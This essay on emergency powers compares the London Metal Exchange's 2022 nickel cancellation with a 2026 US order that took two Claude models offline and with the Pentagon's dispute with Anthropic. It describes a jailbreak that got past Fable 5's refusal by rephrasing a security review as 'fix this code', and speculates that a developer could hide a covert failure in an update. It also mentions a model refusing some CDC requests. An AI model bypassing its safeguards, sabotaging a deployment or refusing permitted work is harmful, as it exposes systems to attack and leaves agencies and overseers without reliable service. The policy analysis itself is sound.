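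### Undoing what a system has already done

A rollback changes which version of the model decides future claims. If the third version wrongly refused 9,000 people, restoring the second does not pay them. Someone has to cancel the third version's decisions, which is a separate power over people who may already have acted on them.

The London Metal Exchange (LME), a market for industrial metals, used the powers to halt and to roll back in a single morning in March 2022, although no governing model was involved. Its chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, first stopped trading in nickel and then cancelled the trades that people had already made. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute.

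Nickel for delivery in three months opened on 7 March at just under $30,000 a tonne and closed at $48,078. In the early hours of 8 March it passed $100,000. Chamberlain woke at about half past five, found nothing in the news to explain the rise and soon concluded that the market had become disorderly. The exchange stopped nickel trading at 8.15. Its clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees every trade and collects collateral, called margin, in case a trader cannot pay. At that morning's prices, LME Clear would have had to demand $19.75 billion in margin from its members at short notice, and the exchange expected at least five of them to default.

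At nine o'clock some two dozen executives met remotely and discussed what to do about the trades made before the halt:

- They could let the trades stand and demand margin at the new prices, at the risk of a chain of defaults.
- They could let the trades stand but demand margin at the previous day's closing price. That came to $570 million, but the head of LME Clear thought it would leave the clearing house with too little collateral.
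- They could change the prices, which would hold traders to bargains that they had never made.
- They could cancel the trades.

Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had stopped being orderly, so Chamberlain went back to what he considered the "last known good state", the close of trading on 7 March, and cancelled every trade made since midnight. Engineers look for a similar point when they roll back software. The cancelled trades were worth $12 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*, and included any made before the market became disorderly.

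The exchange also had a fallback for the missing market price. In its notice halting the market, it announced that LME Clear would temporarily calculate margin from the closing price of 7 March. LME Clear did so for eight days, until trading resumed on 16 March.

Elliott Associates, an American hedge fund, said the cancellation had cost it about $456 million in profits. The trading firm Jane Street put its loss at around $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Both firms sued. Elliott directly challenged only the cancellation and the reasoning behind it, not the halt, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the two acts needed separate justification. The exchange's rules allowed it to halt trading after a large, sudden price movement. They also allowed it to cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate", but both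 sides accepted that under the legislation this meant only in exceptional circumstances.

Lord Justice Males, who wrote the judgment, thought exceptional circumstances were difficult to define and that trying might be undesirable, and Schmitt would have agreed. But the judges held that the ordinary principles of public law applied in full to the exchange, even though traders had accepted its rules by contract. They asked whether it had the power to cancel, whether it had acted fairly and whether its decision was rational, and they gave weight to its expertise and to the urgency. Chamberlain did not need to know what had caused the price rise. Investigators later traced it largely to traders who had bet on a fall and were buying nickel at almost any price to limit their losses.

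Elliott complained that the process was unfair because nobody had asked for its views. Members worried about margin had telephoned Chamberlain that morning, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. The lower court found that the need for a prompt decision excused the lack of consultation, and that the exchange had acted for the market as a whole, not to favour one side. The law firm Linklaters notes that the Court of Appeal treated Elliott's agreements as property, but property that had been subject to the exchange's power of cancellation from the start.

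The exchange won at every stage. According to the LME's *Judicial review*, the lower court ruled for it on 29 November 2023, the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal on 7 October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 January 2025. Three other groups of claimants then dropped their suits. After the first ruling, Jane Street said traders should be confident that an exchange will respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). The litigation shows that a court can closely examine an emergency decision after the event. It is weaker evidence that a court would reverse one, and the final ruling came almost three years after the exchange cancelled the trades.

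In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, fined the exchange £9,245,900 for what it had done before the emergency. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) concerns the exchange's price bands, which automatically rejected trades too far from recent prices. At 4.49 am on 8 March 2022, junior staff in Hong Kong switched the nickel bands off because they were blocking genuine trades. The exchange had not trained them to see that genuine trades could also make a market disorderly, or told them to wake a senior manager. The price rose from $60,000 to over $101,000 in the next eighty minutes. The executives who later halted the market did not learn that the bands were off until about 9 March.

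It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a British exchange, and the fine would have been £13.2 million if the exchange had not settled early. By the regulator's account, the exchange's failings had let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have, so the exchange had helped cause the emergency in which it used its emergency power. A regulator can look for such failings when markets are calm and nobody has to decide within hours whether billions of dollars in trades should stand.

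A benefits agency would find past decisions harder to undo than the exchange did. The exchange cancelled the trades within about twelve hours, before Elliott's trades had fully cleared, while a fault in a benefits model might go unnoticed for a year. The agency can correct wrongful refusals by paying arrears, but a claimant who lost a flat in the meantime will not get it back. Wrongful payments are harder to reverse, because people have spent the money on rent and food. If the fault crept in gradually, the agency would also have to choose a date, as Chamberlain did, and reopen every decision after it, including those the model got right.

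## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026, an American government order took two of Anthropic's models offline. One cabinet member signed it, and both models were off around the world the same night. The order lasted eighteen days and no court ruled on it, whereas the courts took almost three years to finish reviewing the London Metal Exchange's emergency decision. At least one essay treats the affair as proof of Schmitt's claim.

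### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required the security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

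The order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is weaker than the description by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which wrote that the order "explicitly bars" a mandatory licence for such models. The section does not remove existing powers, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under an existing statute without breaching the order, and it did so ten days later.

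Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work on software security. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests for help with hacking and block the answer. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

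Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Officials then spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not promise to withdraw the model.

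At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone before midnight but left its other models running.

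### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick's letter was an order under export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through detailed regulations, where companies can usually look up what needs a licence and for which countries.

With an "is informed" letter, the bureau instead tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new American regulation. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*,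 but it had not used one to cut off all foreigners.

The letter cited section 744.22, a regulation on military intelligence. It allows the bureau to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain how those countries' intelligence services might use the models, and that it also covered citizens of every other foreign country.

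The letter also relied on section 4817 of the federal code's title on national defence, a part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Miami Herald cites an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would stay in force until the bureau sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

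On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had given public notice and consulted other agencies, as section 4817 requires, and who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licences, according to S&P Global (2026). That may describe the bureau's usual practice, but the members had asked about section 4817, which has its own procedure.

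### Whether using a model is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, which runs on servers in the United States. The answer travels to Canada, but the weights stay on the servers. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the controlled item is. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model as possible controlled items.

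Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Indian engineer in San Francisco who works directly with the weights would probably need a licence. But a control on weights would not affect the programmer in Toronto, who never receives them.

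Outputs might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use something already under export control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That theory could make an answer containing working attack code an export, but not a summary of a novel. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models and did not single out any dangerous outputs.

Access is the hardest to fit under the bureau's regulations, though it was what almost all users lost. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside those regulations, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

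The department could reply that foreign companies can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has often complained of this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, and the rule on deemed exports still leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January, the House also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, takes the bill as a sign that export controls have not traditionally covered remote access.

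On 15 June, when the letter was still secret, Rozenshtein wrote that the government had at least a plausible legal framework. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. The later essay in the Harvard Law Review called the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. It concluded that if access is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

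### A lawsuit without a judgment

The 2018 Act makes a court challenge harder than usual by exempting export control decisions from the provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act that people normally use to sue federal agencies. Those provisions let judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained.

The exemption prevents a company from bringing an ordinary claim that Lutnick acted arbitrarily, but the company can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. Such a claim is difficult to win because judges often defer to the government on national security. *The Captured Exception*, the essay that reads the affair through Schmitt, goes too far when it says that the exemption ruled out a court challenge in advance.

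Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, brought such a case on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

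Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". The next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on, and it may not get one of its own if the government again lifts its order within three weeks.

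### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, gave the administration's version. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that he believed could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used the export control as a last resort when it refused. Officials had also shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt that they had proof, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that he was making a "bad decision".

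Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described a much smaller problem. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company also denied refusing to fix anything. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that Anthropic complained that officials gave it a ninety-minute ultimatum and no technical details. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

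Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5*, but not in its first statement, that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said every other model it tested could do the same, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had privately shown the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, and she largely agreed with the company. She said the researchers took code with known weaknesses and planted some new ones. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it to "fix this code", the kind of request that people who defend computer systems make every day.

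The two sides may disagree less than it seems about whether Anthropic refused to act. Even by the officials' account, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. That could seem like a refusal to an official who believed a cyberweapon was in public use, and a reasonable request to an executive with ninety minutes to answer.

The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the danger was, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members pressed him about the analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers from the centre have tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards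 and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

The government did not restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Some observers suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. A judge found that decision illegal in August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

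Officials also gave different reasons for the order, which made it hard to tell when the emergency would be over. Sacks wanted Anthropic to repair the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could work on its safeguards, but it had no control over when the government would finish securing those systems.

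### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

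According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the letter of 30 June based this decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. The department reserved the right to demand licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

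Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The order was formally a halt, but the government used it to get a change in the product and a say over future products.

This resembles the guardian who telephones a benefits agency and threatens to switch off its model. The executive order of 2 June had made early government access to models voluntary, but in July Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. On 26 June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked it to do so. OpenAI may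 have had its own reasons to agree, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

### "Prerogative either way"

*The Captured Exception* treats the executive order as the normal rule and Lutnick's letter as Schmitt's exception. It argues that the government kept the freedom to decide each case as it liked by declining to write a general licensing law, and that the letter showed who held that power. The essay was written before the models returned, but it argues that their return would change nothing. It would be "a pardon rather than an acquittal", because the official who took access away at his discretion would also be restoring it at his discretion.

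The executive order and the letter do not fit these roles well. The executive order contained no ban on licensing, so the letter did not suspend one. Congress, the courts and the rest of export law kept working throughout, and even according to the essay, the constitutional order still functions. The episode was therefore not an exception under Schmitt's narrow definition.

Lutnick also claimed a power under a 2018 statute that Congress could amend. The letter threatened penalties, and Anthropic took the threat seriously because prosecutors and courts would normally enforce them. To that extent, the letter worked because the legal order was intact.

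The weakness in this reply is that the statute may not cover access to a model. If it doesn't, Lutnick acted without legal authority, and the models still went offline. For eighteen days, the order's legality did not affect whether anyone could use Fable 5. This is the best evidence for Schmitt in the affair, because it shows that an official can get obedience first and leave the legal argument for later, at least for a few weeks.

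It is less clear which official this was. Lutnick signed the letter, but Bessent had pressed Amodei beforehand, White House officials had taken part, and the NSA had looked at the findings. The president could have overruled or dismissed any of the officials involved. The four members of Congress who asked who would decide on restoring access were raising something close to Schmitt's question, which they could not answer from the letter alone.

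The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic decided to extend the shutdown to Americans, though it had little choice that Friday evening. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this and was really trying to remove Fable 5 for everyone. With more time, the company might have reopened the model to customers who could prove they were American, although checking so many people would have been slow and expensive. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, because it gave American customers such as Legion a reason to object to an order that was formally about foreigners.

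The quick reversal is weak evidence that the system corrected itself. More than a hundred security researchers had protested, members of both parties had asked for explanations, and a lawsuit was under way, but there is no sign that any of this forced Lutnick to end the order. The administration had talked of a short measure from the beginning. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks's hope that Anthropic would fix the problem and that the government would then lift the control "as soon as possible". Lutnick ended the order after getting commitments from the company, much as a commissarial dictator ends a commission once the task is done. The episode would be better evidence of legal limits if he had wanted to keep the models offline and a court had made him restore them.

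The reversal does not confirm the essay's view either. On that view, both a continued ban and its removal prove unlimited power, so neither outcome is much evidence for or against it. A court judgment against the order would have tested the view, because Lutnick would have had to obey or defy the judgment.

The essay's historical comparison also supports legal limits more than it supports Schmitt. In the 1680s the English Crown used a writ called *quo warranto* ("by what warrant") to make corporations show what authority they had for their privileges, and it won a judgment that stripped the City of London of its charter. The Crown went to court first, which Lutnick did not have to do. But according to the essay, the law curtailed such uses of the writ after the revolution of 1688. If so, lawmakers have limited a power of this kind before.

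Its most convincing criticisms come from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that official commands can fail so badly as rules that they no longer count as law. The essay finds four such failures in the letter: it targeted a single company, its rationale was secret, nobody could comply with it as written, and it conflicted with the policy announced ten days earlier. The charge of conflict is the weakest, since the executive order had not ruled out licensing. The other failures are serious, but a better statute could prevent them by applying to every developer of models with similar abilities, requiring published reasons, and allowing time to comply where the danger permits.

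Rozenshtein reaches much the same conclusion without drawing on Schmitt. He argues that if the government is going to switch advanced models on and off, Congress has to set "meaningful standards and a defined process". Amodei had called for something similar on 10 June, two days before the letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

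Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks that could be one such standard. It would measure how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the report's findings would score low on the first measure. But, as with the count of households without water in the river basin, somebody has to choose the models for comparison and assign the score. A developer has a commercial reason to score its own flaws leniently, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

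### Models that governed no one

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no government decisions. When they went offline, customers lost a product but could use Anthropic's older models. No pension claims piled up, and nobody had to decide who would govern in the meantime. Anthropic's quick compliance is therefore poor evidence of how easily a state could halt a governing model. Officials who expected 32,000 pension claims a month to go unanswered would have more reason to delay, ask for an exemption or ignore the order.

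The order came closest to causing public harm by affecting foreign governments that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the letter, the Trump administration had issued a memorandum on AI and national security directing American agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which the country's forces depend. Just Security observed that Washington then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum was meant to prevent at home. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

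If a Canadian province had been using a rented copy of Fable 5 to decide disability benefits claims, those decisions would also have stopped that Friday evening. Nobody in Washington would have had to consider how well the model was deciding claims or who would decide them on Monday. Even if the province's law had named a guardian, defined what would trigger a halt and given a court the final decision on any halt, it would not have kept the model running.

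## Developers as holders of the override

Anthropic's own staff shut down two Claude models in June 2026 because of Lutnick's letter, but they could have done so without one. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can close a customer's account, add a filter, change the model's standing instructions or send the customer's questions to another version. This may break a contract, and the customer may later win damages, but the developer doesn't need anyone's agreement first.

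A customer with its own copy of the weights, such as a ministry that runs a model on its own computers, can halt the model without the developer's help, and can roll it back if it has kept earlier versions. The customer still depends on the developer for a new version unless it can train one itself.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. After that, nobody, including the developer, can halt every copy. A government with enough engineers and computers can retrain such a model for its own purposes, though the retrained model may keep tendencies from its original training.

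| Where the model runs | Who can halt it | Who can roll it back | Who can supply a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| The customer's computers | The customer | The customer, if it kept old versions | Usually only the developer |
| Anywhere, from public weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | Anyone able to retrain it |

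A customer can also stop using a rented model, which in effect halts it for that customer alone. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how much control a developer keeps once the customer has its own copy.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical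 means of enforcing its terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's new platform, GenAI.mil. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

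Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later described a meeting on 4 December 2025 in terms close to Schmitt's. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. On that account, a company would have decided on the exception in the middle of a military operation. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. Anthropic also could not have stopped the model, so an officer whose call went unanswered could have gone ahead in breach of the contract.

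Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a status meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without its restrictions.

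Amodei refused on 26 February but accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He said "This decision is final" and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

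Federal agencies acted before the paperwork was complete. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that Friday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. As with the export order, officials secured compliance before they had to find legal grounds for it.

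### Whether Anthropic could stop Claude during an operation

In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration on 17 March, the under secretary said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

Michael's main evidence of intent was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that, according to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had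 told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Michael identified no action Anthropic had taken to stop that use.

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The weights do not change by themselves, and Anthropic cannot send out an update as a phone maker does. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before it replaces the old one. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence against this.

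The government then changed its argument. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer mentioned interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon). They said the danger was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

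The government first claimed that Anthropic could halt the Pentagon's copy, and then that Anthropic controlled the replacement. The later claim is harder to dismiss. A developer that wanted a model to fail in some rare circumstance might be able to hide this from the Pentagon's testers. But that is true of any developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. It also had not explained why its own tests would miss such a fault.

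The court record contains one case in which Claude refused work from a federal agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which rejected some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the record contains no sign that anyone meant to obstruct the agency. When a public body relies on a commercial model, safeguards designed for the general public may be a more likely cause of trouble than sabotage.

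### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to go to two courts. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin set aside the designation under that law, holding that the law covers secret attacks on a system, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The judge also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand.

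Several of the broken rules were meant to restrain an official who claims an emergency. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Kelsen's objection to letting a party to a dispute judge it applies here. Hegseth also had to determine that no less intrusive measure was available, and he stated that none was without discussing any alternatives. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

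The other law, passed in 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

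The majority was right that supplying the next version is a form of control. A customer could refuse every update and keep its old copy, but it would fall further behind each year. But every developer has this control, so on the majority's reading the law could reach almost any AI supplier that refuses a use the government wants. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

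The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI. It said the older law had a narrower definition and did not reject Lin's reading of that law.

The appeals court was also more tolerant of haste, accepting that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it. The company received the supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon was meanwhile requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. It is strange for an emergency to leave no time for a hearing but allow half a year of continued use, although replacing software that is in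 use during a war takes time.

When the court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. A court that reasons this way will rarely stop an emergency measure while the emergency lasts.

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael announced after the August judgment that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". This did not contradict the ruling, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. Because Hegseth had used two laws, a defeat under one did not restore Anthropic's access to Pentagon contracts.

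Neither case is over. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's judgment (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

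Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The March ruling that first blocked the government's measures, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, records that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could look for a supplier willing to allow all lawful uses. The courts had to decide what else the government could do to a company that had refused those terms.

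### Whether a state should need its supplier's consent

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the public cannot vote out the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that national security should not end judicial review, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". An analysis on Lawfare, a website on national security law, also grants that Claude raises some real concerns about the supplier's reliability, though it concludes that the designation went beyond the statute.

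The argument is even stronger for a governing model. Suppose parliament tightens the test for disability benefits, and the developer of the agency's model considers the new test cruel. If the developer's contract forbids "unfair denial of benefits", it could claim a veto over a policy that voters had just chosen. It might have humane reasons, but another supplier could use the same clause to protect its own business or help a party it favours.

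The best argument for the supplier is that "lawful" may be a weak limit on what a government does with a model. In practice, the government's own lawyers usually decide first whether a planned use is lawful, and a court may not consider it for years, if ever. The law may also not cover what a new technology makes possible, as Amodei argued about surveillance. A government that wanted to do something cruel has usually needed thousands of clerks, soldiers and police officers, some of whom might refuse. If a model does their work, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties left able to refuse.

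The way a supplier refuses matters a great deal. If it states its limits before signing a contract, an elected government can still buy elsewhere, and the public can see what the disagreement is about. If it switches off a water model during a drought because it dislikes how the government is using it, there is no time to find a substitute. The case for democratic control is strongest against this kind of sudden halt, while the case for a supplier's conscience is strongest when the supplier refuses openly, as Anthropic did, judging by the court record.

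Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check on the government. According to a press report, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. One company's refusal restrains a government only if its competitors also refuse or their models are much worse. Competitors are less likely to refuse if the government can blacklist companies that do.

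### Who can stop a model inside the company

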